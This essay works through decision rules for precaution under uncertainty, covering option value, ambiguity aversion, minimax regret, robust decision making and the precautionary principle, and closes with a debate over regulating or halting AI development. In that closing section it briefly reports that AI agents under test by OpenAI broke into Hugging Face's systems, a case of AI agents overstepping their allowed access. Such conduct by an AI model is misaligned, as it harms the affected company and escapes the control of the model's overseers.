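In the last column, people can stop adding to the stock but can't remove any of it. Bad news would leave them with more of the substance than they want, which gives them a further reason to consume less now. Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, identified this irreversibility effect in 1974. The effect reinforces the precautionary effect if P ≥ 2A and one of the three sufficient cases applies. At a relative risk aversion of 0.5, Gollier and colleagues found that more informative research reduced the best consumption from 10 to less than 2. At a relative risk aversion of 2, the irreversibility effect opposes the wealth effect, and the outcome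 is uncertain. In their simulations, improving the research slightly lowered consumption over one range and raised it over another.

### What people's risk aversion implies

Gollier and colleagues cite estimates of relative risk aversion from 0.1 to 100, a range too wide to settle whether expecting to learn argues for more protection now or less. In a later review, *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and found that journals tend to publish the larger ones. After correcting for this, they put the average at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

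With an average risk aversion of 1, better research doesn't change how much society should consume now if people can remove the stock. At 2 to 7, better research is a reason to consume more now, unless the stock is hard enough to remove. On these figures, attitudes to risk give little support to the idea that expecting to learn should make society more careful today, so most of the support has to come from the harm being irreversible.

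However, these figures are an imperfect guide. The studies behind them separate people's dislike of risk from their willingness to move consumption between periods, whereas v in the model represents both. The figures also describe how people save and invest, and a government may have good reasons to treat a public danger differently.

Several early climate-economy models found that learning had little or no effect on policy. These models used a logarithmic v, which has a relative risk aversion of exactly 1, and had no irreversibility constraint. Gollier and colleagues suggest that these two features together could explain the finding.

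### Efficient precaution and competitive markets

These results limit the economic case for the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, connect the principle with option value and identify conditions under which it is an efficient guide. In *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich (2012) agree that irreversibility can justify keeping options open when the future is more uncertain, but they call the economic basis for this prescription "weak" because other effects can offset it. Gollier (2001), in *Precautionary principle*, concludes that the principle sometimes gives good advice and sometimes bad, so governments still need to compare costs and benefits in each case.

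Gollier and Treich (2003) find that precaution is unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or when pollution is global, even where it is efficient. The launch example shows one reason. With a 10% chance of harm, waiting costs the launcher 10 and saves an expected 15, so a planner who counts everyone's losses should wait. If the launcher is a firm that bears only a tenth of the harm, waiting saves the firm an expected 1.5 and still costs it 10, so it launches. A country that produces a small part of the world's emissions faces a similar choice, since it would pay the full cost of its own restraint and share the benefit with every other country. Better forecasts would not solve this problem, because the firm and the planner agree on the odds and still choose differently.

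### Comparing the costs of undoing each mistake

A planner who doesn't know the shape of v can still compare the cost of undoing the protection with the cost of undoing the harm. Suppose the planner will know next year whether a danger is real and could buy the protection then at the same price. Let S be the loss from protecting now and finding that the danger was not real. It includes the money that the planner can't recover and anything given up in the meantime. Let L be the lasting damage from waiting a year when the danger was real, measured by the cost of repairing it or, if nobody can repair it, by its full value. If p is the chance that the danger is real, protecting now is better when

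pL > (1 − p)S.

This simple version leaves out interest and risk aversion, and it applies only if the evidence really does arrive within the year.

Suppose the town by the lake would lose trout worth 500 if it waited a year and the danger was real. A treatment plant would protect them, but 90 of its cost would be wasted if the lake turned out to be safe, so the plant is worth building now only if the chance of danger is above about 15%. A temporary ban on phosphate detergents would protect the trout equally well for the year and would cost 20 if it proved unnecessary, so the ban is worth imposing once the chance is above about 4%. If the town puts the chance at 10%, it should impose the ban now and decide about the plant next year.

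## How to choose when forecasters disagree

The town by the lake could decide because it had an estimate of the chance of danger, 10%. Forecasters often disagree about such estimates. One may say 1% and another 20%, and the decision then depends on how the planner handles the disagreement.

In the launch example, the planner either launches a technology now or waits for one period and learns whether it is harmful. Suppose there is a third course, which is to launch now with a safeguard. The safeguard costs 2 and cuts the later loss from 150 to 60 if the technology turns out to be harmful. If p is the chance of harm, the expected payoffs are:

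- Launch: 10 + 30(1 − p) − 150p = 40 − 180p
- Launch with the safeguard: 10 − 2 + 30(1 − p) − 60p = 38 − 90p
- Wait: 30(1 − p) = 30 − 30p

The safeguard is better than a plain launch when p is above 2.2%, and better than waiting when p is below 13.3%.

| Course | Chance of harm 1% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 38.2 | 22 | 4 |
| Safeguard | 37.1 | 29 | 20 |
| Wait | 29.7 | 27 | 24 |

Two forecasters who say 3% and 13% differ by a factor of more than four, yet both would choose the safeguard. If they say 1% and 10%, the worried forecaster wants the safeguard and the calmer one thinks it wastes 1.1. Both think the safeguard is better than waiting, so the planner can rule out waiting. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that decision theorists agree nobody should choose an option if another is at least as good in every case and better in some.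 With forecasts of 1% and 20%, that test rules out none of the options. The calmer forecaster wants to launch and the worried one wants to wait, so the planner needs another rule.

### Averaging the forecasts

The simplest rule is to give each forecast a weight and take the average. With equal weights, forecasts of 1% and 10% average 5.5%, and the safeguard is the best choice, worth 33.05 against 30.1 for launching and 28.35 for waiting. Forecasts of 1% and 20% average 10.5%, and the safeguard is still best, at 28.55 against 26.85 for waiting and 21.1 for launching. Waiting becomes the best choice only if the planner puts more than about 65% of the weight on the 20% forecast.

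In machine learning and weather prediction, an average of several models is often more accurate than any one of them (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*). But nobody can check forecasts of a harm that has never happened against outcomes, as weather forecasters do every day, so deciding how much weight to give each forecast in the average is a matter of judgement.

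The main objection to averaging is that it hides the reasons for the disagreement. Two forecasters who both say 10.5% produce the same average as two who say 1% and 20%, but finding out who is right would help only in the second case. A planner who could find out before choosing would launch if the 1% forecast was right and wait if the 20% forecast was right. That plan is worth 31.1 on average, or 2.55 more than the safeguard. A planner can meet the objection by keeping both forecasts on file, averaging them only when a choice is due, and changing the weights as evidence arrives.

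Any particular set of weights is harder to defend. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014) examines the case for protecting New Orleans against the strongest hurricanes, at a cost of about $20 billion. Under its starting assumptions, the protection brings benefits of $1.3 billion if the planner discounts the future at 7% a year, and $6 billion at 3%. If the chance of flooding rises fivefold over the century and a flood does $60 billion of damage, the benefits rise to $4.8 billion at 7% and $46 billion at 3%. Whether the weighted average exceeds $20 billion depends almost entirely on the weights. Kalra and colleagues warn that people who know this may press for the assumptions that favour the project they already want.

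*Collective Risk-Taking Decisions with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (2003) derives weights for the special case in which the members of a group can share risks efficiently. The group should then weight each member's pessimism by that member's tolerance for risk, so the views of people who are readier to bear risk count for more. This rule suits investors who can trade with one another better than it suits a public danger, because the people exposed to a public danger usually can't sell their share of the risk.

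### Planning for the worst forecast

A more cautious planner judges each option by the forecast that makes it look worst, and then picks the option with the best of these worst results. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) gave this rule, called maxmin expected utility, its standard form. If C is the set of probability models that the planner takes seriously, the planner chooses the option f that maximises

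min E_P[u(f)], taken over every P in C,

where u is the usual measure of how good an outcome is and E_P is the average under model P. With forecasts of 1% and 10%, the worst results are 22 for launching, 29 for the safeguard and 27 for waiting, so the planner buys the safeguard. With forecasts of 1% and 20%, they are 4, 20 and 24, so the planner waits.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from a list of conditions on a person's choices. The most distinctive condition, uncertainty aversion, requires someone who is indifferent between two options to find a mixture of them at least as good as either, because the mixture spreads the bet over more than one model. Anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as if they had a set of models and judged each option only by the model that is worst for it.

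The most extreme model in the set can therefore determine the rule's choice. Suppose 99 forecasters say 1% and one says 20%. The average is 1.2%, and at that risk the planner should launch without buying the safeguard, but a maxmin planner still waits. Someone could block the launch by getting one alarming model added to the set.

A defender of maxmin can reply that the set need not contain every published model, because in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem the set describes the planner's own choices. That is a fair answer for an individual, but a public authority has to say openly which models it admits, and under maxmin admitting a single model can determine the decision.

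### Degrees of ambiguity aversion

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that lies between averaging and maxmin. One of their complaints about maxmin is that an observer can't tell whether a planner with a large set of models knows less than other people or is just more cautious. Their rule separates the planner's beliefs from the planner's attitude to ambiguity, the economists' word for deep uncertainty.

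The planner first works out what an option is worth under each model. The planner then applies a function φ to each of these values and averages the results, using weights that show how credible each model is. With equal weights on 1% and 20%, an option's score is

½φ(payoff at 1%) + ½φ(payoff at 20%).

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary averaging. If φ bends downward, the planner marks down options whose value depends heavily on which model is right. In the version with constant aversion, φ(x) = −(1/α)e^(−αx), and a larger α means a stronger dislike of ambiguity. The table gives the certain payoff that such a planner would consider just as good as each option:

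| Ambiguity aversion α | Launch | Safeguard | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (averaging) | 21.1 | 28.55 | 26.85 | Safeguard |
| 0.02 | 18.2 | 27.8 | 26.8 | Safeguard |
| 0.1 | 10.6 | 25.3 | 26.4 | Wait |
| Unlimited (maxmin) | 4 | 20 | 24 | Wait |

The choice changes at an α of about 0.054. A planner with that much aversion would give up about 1.9 of the safeguard's average payoff of 28.55 to remove the doubt about which forecast is right. With forecasts of 1% and 10%, the safeguard is the best choice at every level of aversion, because it has the highest average payoff and the best worst case.

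A single dissenter has less power under this rule. If the planner gives the 20% forecast a weight of one in a hundred and has an α of 0.1, the right choice is the safeguard, whereas an averaging planner would launch and a maxmin planner would wait. But the planner has to supply both the weights and α, and people who disagree about the danger may well disagree about these too. A government could still use the rule to work out how much ambiguity aversion would justify waiting, and then consider whether that much is reasonable.

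### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed comparing each option with the best that the planner could have done. Regret is the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded if the planner had known the true model. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. With forecasts of 1% and 20%, the regrets are:

| Course | If 1% is right | If 20% is right | Largest regret |
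|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Safeguard | 1.1 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 8.5 | 0 | 8.5 |

The planner buys the safeguard. The planner would also buy it if the forecasts were 1% and 10%, because its largest regret would be 1.1, compared with 7 for launching and 8.5 for waiting.

A maxmin planner waits when the forecasts are 1% and 20% because the rule depends only on the 20% forecast, and waiting is better by 4 if that forecast is right. Minimax regret also counts what the planner loses by waiting if the danger is small, so a high forecast has to be more extreme to decide the outcome. If the lowest forecast is 1%, a maxmin planner waits once the highest passes 13.3%, and a minimax-regret planner waits once it passes 27.5%.

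Lempert and colleagues list several faults that Savage saw in the rule. It can be undemocratic, because it gives a view the same weight whether one person or a thousand people hold it. It can also reward people for lying about how likely they think each future is.

*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) recounts the best-known objection, which Herman Chernoff raised in 1954. Adding an option that nobody chooses can change the choice among the others. Suppose a buyer offers the planner a certain 29 for the rights to the technology, and the forecasts are again 1% and 20%. If 20% is right, selling is now the best course, so the safeguard's regret in that case rises from 4 to 9. Waiting still has a largest regret of 8.5, and selling has one of 9.2. The planner therefore rejects the offer but switches from the safeguard to waiting, despite having learned nothing new about the technology. An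 averaging or maxmin planner would accept the 29.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any rule based on regrets has this fault, unless the rule amounts to minimising the expected cost under some fixed probabilities. *Econometrics For Decision Making* argues that the fault matters only if it makes people worse off. Minimax regret need never lead the planner to an option that is inferior whatever the truth turns out to be, and in the example both waiting and the safeguard are defensible. This is a good answer for a planner working alone, but in a public dispute someone could steer the result by adding options, so the parties should settle the list before anyone calculates the regrets.

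### Plans that change when news arrives

Staged protection depends on planners later carrying out the plan they make today. Planners who dislike ambiguity may not carry it out, even if nothing unforeseen happens. A variant of an example Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 shows why.

Suppose a harm will arrive by one of three routes, A, B or C. Everyone puts the chance of A at one in three, but nobody knows how the remaining two-thirds divides between B and C. The planner has already blocked C and can block only one more route. Blocking B gives a two-in-three chance of stopping the harm, whereas the chance from blocking A could be as low as one in three, so a maxmin planner intends to block B. Then an inspection rules out C. The chance of A is now at least one in three, while the chance of B could be zero, so the planner blocks A instead.

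A planner who foresees this change of mind would rather cancel the inspection. Without an inspection, the planner blocks B and has a two-in-three chance of success. With an inspection, the planner blocks A, which guarantees only a one-in-three chance. Free information can therefore sometimes hurt an ambiguity-averse planner who can't commit to a plan, whereas in the earlier sections it could never hurt a planner who was free to ignore it.

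One remedy is to commit in advance to blocking B. Another is to enlarge the set of models until the best plan today matches the best choice after each possible piece of news. In the example, the planner would then block A from the start. But the enlarged set allows the chance of A to be anything from one in nine to certainty, although everyone had agreed that it was one in three. The planner therefore becomes consistent by ignoring something that people know. The launch example does not have this problem because waiting reveals the whole truth, which leaves no ambiguity in the second period.

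Whether a planner who minimises regret sticks to a plan can depend on whether they still count options they have given up. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, identify when counting them guarantees a form of consistency over time. If the buyer's offer of 29 expires, a planner who still measures regret against it will wait, as before, while one who no longer counts it will go back to the safeguard. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) sets out conditions that define a consistent version of minimax regret.

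The planner must also be able to learn from experience. Suppose the two forecasters apply their figures of 1% and 20% to every technology of the same type, and 14 such technologies turn out to be harmless. If neither forecaster changes their figure for the next one, a maxmin planner still faces forecasts of 1% and 20%, and still waits. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) addresses this by attaching a weight to each model and revising the weights as evidence arrives. Fourteen harmless cases are about twenty times more likely if the 1% forecast is right than if the 20% forecast is. If the planner scales down the regrets under the 20% forecast accordingly, launching has the smallest weighted regret.

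### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

The rules so far take a short list of options and models and return a choice. Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, uses a computer to search for a policy that does tolerably well under a very large number of models. The analysts and the parties to the dispute first list the available actions, the uncertainties outside anyone's control, the possible relationships between them, and the standards by which people would judge the results. The computer then combines these into hundreds to millions of scenarios, calculates the regret of each strategy in each scenario, and looks for scenarios in which a promising strategy does badly. The analysts use these scenarios to improve the strategy, then repeat the search.

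Lempert and colleagues call a strategy robust if its regret is small across a wide range of futures and standards. They would rather include too many futures in the search than too few, since leaving out one that matters does more harm than including an implausible one. A maxmin planner has to be more selective, because a single extreme model could determine the choice. In robust decision making, participants examine the scenarios in which a plan fails and judge whether to take them seriously.

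In the launch example, suppose a regret of up to 5 is tolerable. Launching meets this standard if the chance of harm is below 7.8%, waiting meets it if the chance is above 5%, and the safeguard meets it if the chance is between zero and 21.7%. The parties only have to agree on whether the chance of harm could plausibly exceed about 22%, not on a forecast. These ranges depend on the tolerance, which someone has to set. If the parties would tolerate a regret of only up to 1, the safeguard would qualify only between 1.1% and 15%.

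The search should also cover assumptions that the forecasters share. Both assume that the safeguard cuts the loss to 60. If it cuts the loss only to 120, it is never better than both launching and waiting, whatever the chance of harm. At a 20% chance, its regret rises from 4 to 16, and a minimax-regret planner choosing between forecasts of 1% and 20% should wait. The case for a compromise safeguard can therefore depend as much on how well it works as on how likely the harm is.

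Lempert and colleagues tried the method on global sustainable development over the twenty-first century, with RAND experts standing in for the parties to the debate. They found no fixed strategy that was robust. Their preferred strategy, which they called "Safety Valve", responded to events but still performed poorly in some futures. People still have to use their judgement about such futures, but the method shows them which futures they are treating as unimportant when they choose a strategy.

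Some people may prefer a strategy that does very well in a few futures to a robust one that does tolerably in most. Lempert and colleagues mention entrepreneurs who will risk a great deal for a small chance of great wealth, and leaders who believe their nation or group is owed major redress for past wrongs.

### Agreeing on an action without agreeing on the odds

Kalra and colleagues recommend a process called "agree-on-decisions", in which analysts test the policies under everyone's assumptions before anyone has to agree. In one of their examples, a local government must choose among three plans for managing a forest and the floods downstream. Four experts disagree about future rainfall and the demand for timber. Plan 1 is best if the future resembles the past. If rainfall and timber demand both rise, Plan 1 scores −2 and the best plan, Plan 2, scores 3, so Plan 1 has a regret of 5. Plans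 2 and 3 never have a regret of more than 1. The government can reject Plan 1 without deciding which expert is right, and choose between the other two on cost or practicality.

Agreement is easiest when the same action is everyone's first choice, as the safeguard is for forecasters at 3% and 13%. Otherwise, agreement depends on what will happen if talks fail. Suppose the two sides forecast 1% and 10%. If nobody may launch without an agreement, the calmer side expects to gain 7.4 by accepting the safeguard instead of waiting, and the worried side expects to gain 2, so both should accept. If the launch will go ahead unless they agree, the calmer side expects to lose 1.1 by accepting, so it has no reason to accept. The worried side expects to gain 7, so it could offer compensation.

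With forecasts of 1% and 20%, the safeguard is neither side's first choice. If the two sides will wait unless they agree, the worried side expects to lose 4 by accepting the safeguard, and the calmer side expects to gain 7.4. The worried side therefore does better to refuse unless it is paid. A payment of between 4 and 7.4 from the calmer side would make both better off by their own forecasts. Companies can make such payments to one another, but compensating a whole population for a risk is much harder.

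Some compromises are bad on everyone's assumptions. Suppose the parties weaken the safeguard so that it still costs 2 but cuts the loss only from 150 to 140. The calmer forecaster thinks it produces a net loss of 1.9. The worried forecaster thinks it breaks even, and still considers waiting better by 20. Compromises are most likely to fail in this way when the protection does little until it is complete, as with a flood wall that still has a gap in it.

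It can also be a mistake to consider only options whose odds nobody disputes. Henry and Henry (2002) prove in *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle* that, for a wide class of preferences, a planner who does this will choose badly. In one of their examples, there are two investments and two scientific theories. The chance of a bad outcome is 50% under both theories, but the chance of a catastrophe is 1% under one and 5% under the other. The chance of a windfall also differs. The hedged investment loses 20 if things go badly and gains 11 if they go well, so it loses 4.5 on average under both theories. The unhedged investment gains 4 on average under one theory and loses 4 under the other, so its average is better than the hedge's under both. Someone who especially feared the unhedged investment's worst loss, 110, might still prefer the hedge.

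All of these methods assume that the parties are trying to solve the same problem. Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, point out that in many policy disputes they are not. If one side sees the launch as a gamble with known stakes and the other thinks that nobody has the right to impose such a risk, a better estimate of p will not settle their disagreement. Lempert and Turner argue that the usual tools of risk analysis handle such disputes poorly because they work within a single framing, so they adapt robust decision making to compare choices under several framings.

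### Optimists, pessimists and the value of research

People can also read the same scientific evidence differently. A two-period model of a suspect product shows how this affects their willingness to wait for research. A government can either authorise the product irreversibly now, or ban it for one period and decide again after scientists report.

Suppose the best estimate of the chance that a product is harmful is 5%, but people give that estimate only 70% weight. Extreme optimists assign the remaining 30% to the product being harmless and act as if the chance of harm were 3.5%, while extreme pessimists assign it to the product being harmful and act as if the chance were 33.5%. Someone halfway between acts as if it were 18.5%. In each period, the product brings a benefit of 20 and, if it is harmful, does damage of 100. Research will remove the doubt, and everyone will then act on either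 3.5% or 33.5%. The more optimistic people are, the more likely they think the lower figure is.

The extreme optimist authorises the product at once, and the extreme pessimist bans it. The research changes neither decision, since each is already sure of the result. The person in the middle expects authorisation now to be worth 2 × (20 − 18.5) = 3. Banning the product now and authorising it only after good news is worth ½ × (20 − 3.5) = 8.25, so this person prefers to wait. If the government could withdraw an authorisation later, the same person would authorise the product now, because its expected benefit in the first period is positive. The prospect of learning therefore makes people in the middle more cautious and has less effect on people near either extreme.

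The model also covers changes of government. If the research will leave some doubt, a much more optimistic or pessimistic successor may ignore the result. A government that expects this has nothing to gain by waiting for the research, so precaution is more common when the same people will make the decisions before and after it. When the median voter is as optimistic as the average citizen, an elected government follows that voter and waits for research less often than a planner who adds up everyone's welfare. The planner values waiting more because the people who expect good news are also the ones it would reassure most.

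## The precautionary principle and the risks of precaution itself

Officials seldom choose among decision rules as explicitly as the planner in the launch example. When they must act on disputed science, many invoke the precautionary principle. Much of its appeal comes from past failures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators often disregarded possible harms because nobody had proved the cause, and by the time researchers had linked asbestos to lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

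Versions of the precautionary principle differ in how much they demand, and only some require anyone to review a measure after adopting it.

### Principle 15 and provisional measures

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. They are to apply this approach "according to their capabilities".

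Under Principle 15, a government can't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone protection, but it can still cite other reasons, including cost. In the launch example, the safeguard costs more than it saves on average when the chance of harm is 1%, so a government could decline to require it for that reason. Principle 15 also covers only the start of protection, not reviewing, tightening or dropping a measure later, so a government can follow it without acting in stages.

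The precautionary principle fits awkwardly with option value. In Pindyck's pollution example, a planner may do well to postpone protection whose cost can't be recovered, solely because of uncertainty. A government could reconcile them by counting the lost chance to decide later as part of a measure's cost. A cheap and temporary measure would then be cost-effective, but an expensive and irreversible one might not be yet.

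Trade law is more explicit about staging. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, countries normally need scientific evidence for their restrictions, but Article 5.7 lets a country adopt a measure "provisionally" when the evidence is insufficient. The country must then seek the missing information and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time". The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) builds on this article and applies similar conditions to environmental and health policy in general.

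In the Commission's scheme, officials must first identify a possible harm and evaluate the science as fully as they can. If they still can't determine the risk with enough certainty, they may take precautionary measures. These should be proportionate to the level of protection society has chosen, consistent with earlier measures in similar cases, and open to review as the science develops. Officials should also compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and they may assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. Their options include funding research, warning the public, setting provisional limits on exposure and tightening controls. The Commission accepts that doing nothing can be the right response, but also that sometimes only a total ban is adequate.

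That closely resembles a staged measure. The weak point is that the Commission sets no time limit. A provisional measure stays in place while the data are inconclusive and the risk seems too high to impose on society. Officials may not use tight budgets or other political priorities to excuse long delays in the research or the review, but some questions stay open for decades even when people work hard on them. In 2003 the European Union provisionally banned five growth hormones in cattle farming, and the ban was still in force twenty years later.

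However, a good reason to avoid a fixed deadline is that some harms appear ten or twenty years after exposure. The Commission points out that people can reduce such a risk only at the time of exposure. If a ban on a slow-acting poison lapsed after five years because nobody had fallen ill, regulators would have learned almost nothing from the absence of illness.

The Commission also wants officials to consider minority scientific opinion if the minority is credible. This resembles adding a model to the set that a maxmin planner considers, but the effect is milder because officials can consider a view and still decide against it.

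### When the innovator must prove safety

Stronger versions of the principle shift the burden of proof. In January 1998, a group of academics and campaigners agreed on the *Wingspread Statement*, which the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American advocacy group, has published. It calls for precaution whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It does not require the threat to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. It places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity "rather than the public". The Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) keeps most of the wording of Principle 15, but drops "cost-effective" and asks the proponent to prove that the activity is harmless.

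Such a rule can work in stages only if the innovator has a way to produce the proof. In the launch example, a launcher who must prove safety can get the answer by waiting one period. Compared with launching at once, the rule leaves society 8.5 worse off at a 1% chance of harm and 20 better off at a 20% chance. If only full-scale use can show whether the technology is harmful, the launcher can never supply the proof. The ban then becomes permanent, and at a 1% chance of harm society forgoes 38.2.

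EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of EU policy, explains that the European Union requires producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives to prove their products are safe. For most other products, consumers have to show the danger, though authorities can shift the burden to the producer case by case. The stricter rule suits medicine because a company can test a drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, before selling it to millions, and a bad result in an early trial harms few people. The rule works much less well for a technology whose small trials are uninformative or can do the full damage.

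### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out the best-known criticism of the precautionary principle most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that if the mere possibility of serious harm is enough to forbid a course of action, the principle forbids regulating, not regulating and everything in between, because regulation creates risks too. For example, slow drug approval protects patients from unsafe medicines but leaves other patients without medicines that would have saved them, and a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal.

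Sunstein argued that people think the precautionary principle gives clear advice because they notice only some of the dangers. They fear losing what they have more than missing what they might gain, and they give extra weight to disasters that come easily to mind. He did not object to weak versions such as Principle 15, which he considered close to truisms, useful mainly against people who demand certain proof of harm before accepting any rule.

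In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues argue that the principle is no worse defined than other decision rules and that people can make it precise by developing and applying it. They also answer the charge that precaution leads people to take bigger risks. They argue that this happens only when someone frames the choice too narrowly, for example by studying a drug's side effects and ignoring the disease, and that a cost-benefit analyst can make the same mistake. This is a fair defence, but a planner who widens the frame faces Sunstein's problem, because there are now serious risks on both sides and the planner needs some way to tell which of them should count.

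*A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, limits the precautionary principle to cases where John Rawls thought it reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In these cases, decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care little about any gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face alternatives that could lead to outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner also requires the threats to be realistic, so that nobody can block a project by imagining a disaster.

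In the launch example, waiting never yields less than zero. If the technology is harmful, launching yields −140 without the safeguard and −52 with it. Suppose the planner has forecasts of 1% and 20%, has no reason to trust either, and considers both losses unacceptable. Under Gardiner's principle, the planner should then wait if they care little about the 10 gained by launching early. If the 10 represents a medicine that many people need this year, the principle doesn't apply and the planner needs another rule.

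Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle avoids Sunstein's objection because it recommends a definite course wherever it applies. But it applies only where people agree that the cautious option's worst outcome is tolerable, and many disputes about precaution are over whether it is.

Daniel Steel's reply, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), covers more cases. Steel treats a version of the principle as having three adjustable parts: how much harm is at stake, how good the evidence has to be, and what precaution should follow. The precaution must also be proportionate, which Steel takes to require consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version used to justify the precaution must not also condemn it. Efficiency means choosing the precaution with the lowest cost among those that are consistent.

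Suppose the planner adopts the rule "avoid any course with a plausible chance of losing 100 or more". This rules out a plain launch, which could lose 140. Both the safeguard and waiting pass, and the safeguard costs less (2 versus 10). Now suppose that a year without the technology could also lead to a loss of 120, perhaps from an epidemic it would have stopped. Waiting then fails too, but the safeguard still passes. Sunstein's argument that precaution forbids everything doesn't hold here, because the safeguard risks less than either a plain launch or waiting.

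The argument does succeed if the middle course is too weak. If the safeguard only cuts the later loss from 150 to 120, the planner who uses it could still lose 112, which is over the limit of 100, and in the case with the epidemic all three courses fail. The planner could raise the limit to 115 to allow the safeguard again, but someone who prefers to launch could raise it to 150. In *Navigating Through the Precautionary Principle(s)*, Bravo sorts the philosophical literature partly by whether it treats the conditions about damage and knowledge as fixed or adjustable. Steel treats them as adjustable, which makes the principle usable in many fields but gives each party to a dispute a reason to argue for the limit that produces its preferred answer. As with the list of options under minimax regret, it helps to agree on the limit before anyone works out what it implies.

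### The case for waiting to regulate AI

Both replies work only if people agree on which courses of action could end in catastrophe. People disagree about this for AI, and each side says its own choice is the reversible one.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies real options to legislation. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that when the gap between AI and the law widens, the best response is often to wait. Regulators hold a real option too, and passing a law early gives up some of its value. Existing law still applies in the meantime. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection, product recalls and the courts. He admits that waiting hurts businesses by leaving them uncertain about future rules.

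The reasoning is sound, but Rinehart applies it only to passing a law, which may be hard to repeal. The spread of a technology may also be hard to reverse. The planner in the launch example could prevent the launch while waiting. But if a regulator waits while companies launch, the harm may happen before the regulator acts.

The strength of Rinehart's case depends largely on how long AI laws stay in force, unamended, after the evidence has turned against them, and on how quickly governments act once there is evidence of harm. Speed matters especially for the gravest dangers, where Rinehart writes that detection is more important than prevention. That is true only if there is enough time for governments to act between detecting the danger and suffering the harm.

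Events since then have partly tested Rinehart's view of the option to regulate later. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the heads of leading AI companies called for regulation to slow the development of new models. When Nautilus published *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* in November, the US and Chinese governments were still refusing to impose it. Someone who took the break-in as a clear warning would conclude from this refusal that the option to regulate later is worth less than Rinehart supposed. The Breakthrough Journal's sceptical *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, though it accepts that such systems can do terrible damage. A government that agreed with this assessment might reasonably hold back from sweeping measures.

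The voting rules in the US Congress support both sides. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, explains that an AI bill needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. These thresholds make it doubtful that Congress could act promptly when the evidence arrived. They also apply to a bill that repeals a restriction, so a mistaken law could survive for years. Public opinion might also protect such a law. Wiblin reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly, although opinion could change if a long restriction proved costly.

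### Whether a halt could be undone

A more ambitious form of restraint is to stop developing stronger AI models for a time. Supporters usually describe this as the reversible choice, since people can lift a halt but can't recover from an AI catastrophe. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong contributor wolajacy (2026) argues that a halt would be hard to reverse. Wolajacy attributes AI progress to Moore's law, the long-run growth in computing power, and to rapidly growing investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. If a halt broke that momentum, wolajacy argues, investors might not come back, and the pause would probably turn into an "AI winter", a long period of low funding and slow progress. Wolajacy also thinks that never developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be worse than running a moderate risk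 of human extinction.

Even if all of this is true, the argument gives more support to the claim that an AI winter would prolong a halt, perhaps by decades, than to the claim that it would make the halt permanent. By wolajacy's own account, Moore's law would continue, so computing power would become cheaper each year and a given model would eventually need much less investment. The account also leaves out better training methods, which researchers could keep developing with modest funds.

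Three weeks earlier, Katja Grace, who is known for surveys of AI researchers, had addressed the fear of a permanent halt in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026). She thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology that is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares those who worry about it to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out for fear of never being warm again. She suggests that they also seem to assume today's society is much more capable of acting than future ones will be. Grace considers the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of underregulation. She expects badly designed rules to do harm mostly by slowing AI unintentionally, which she considers the smaller kind of mistake.

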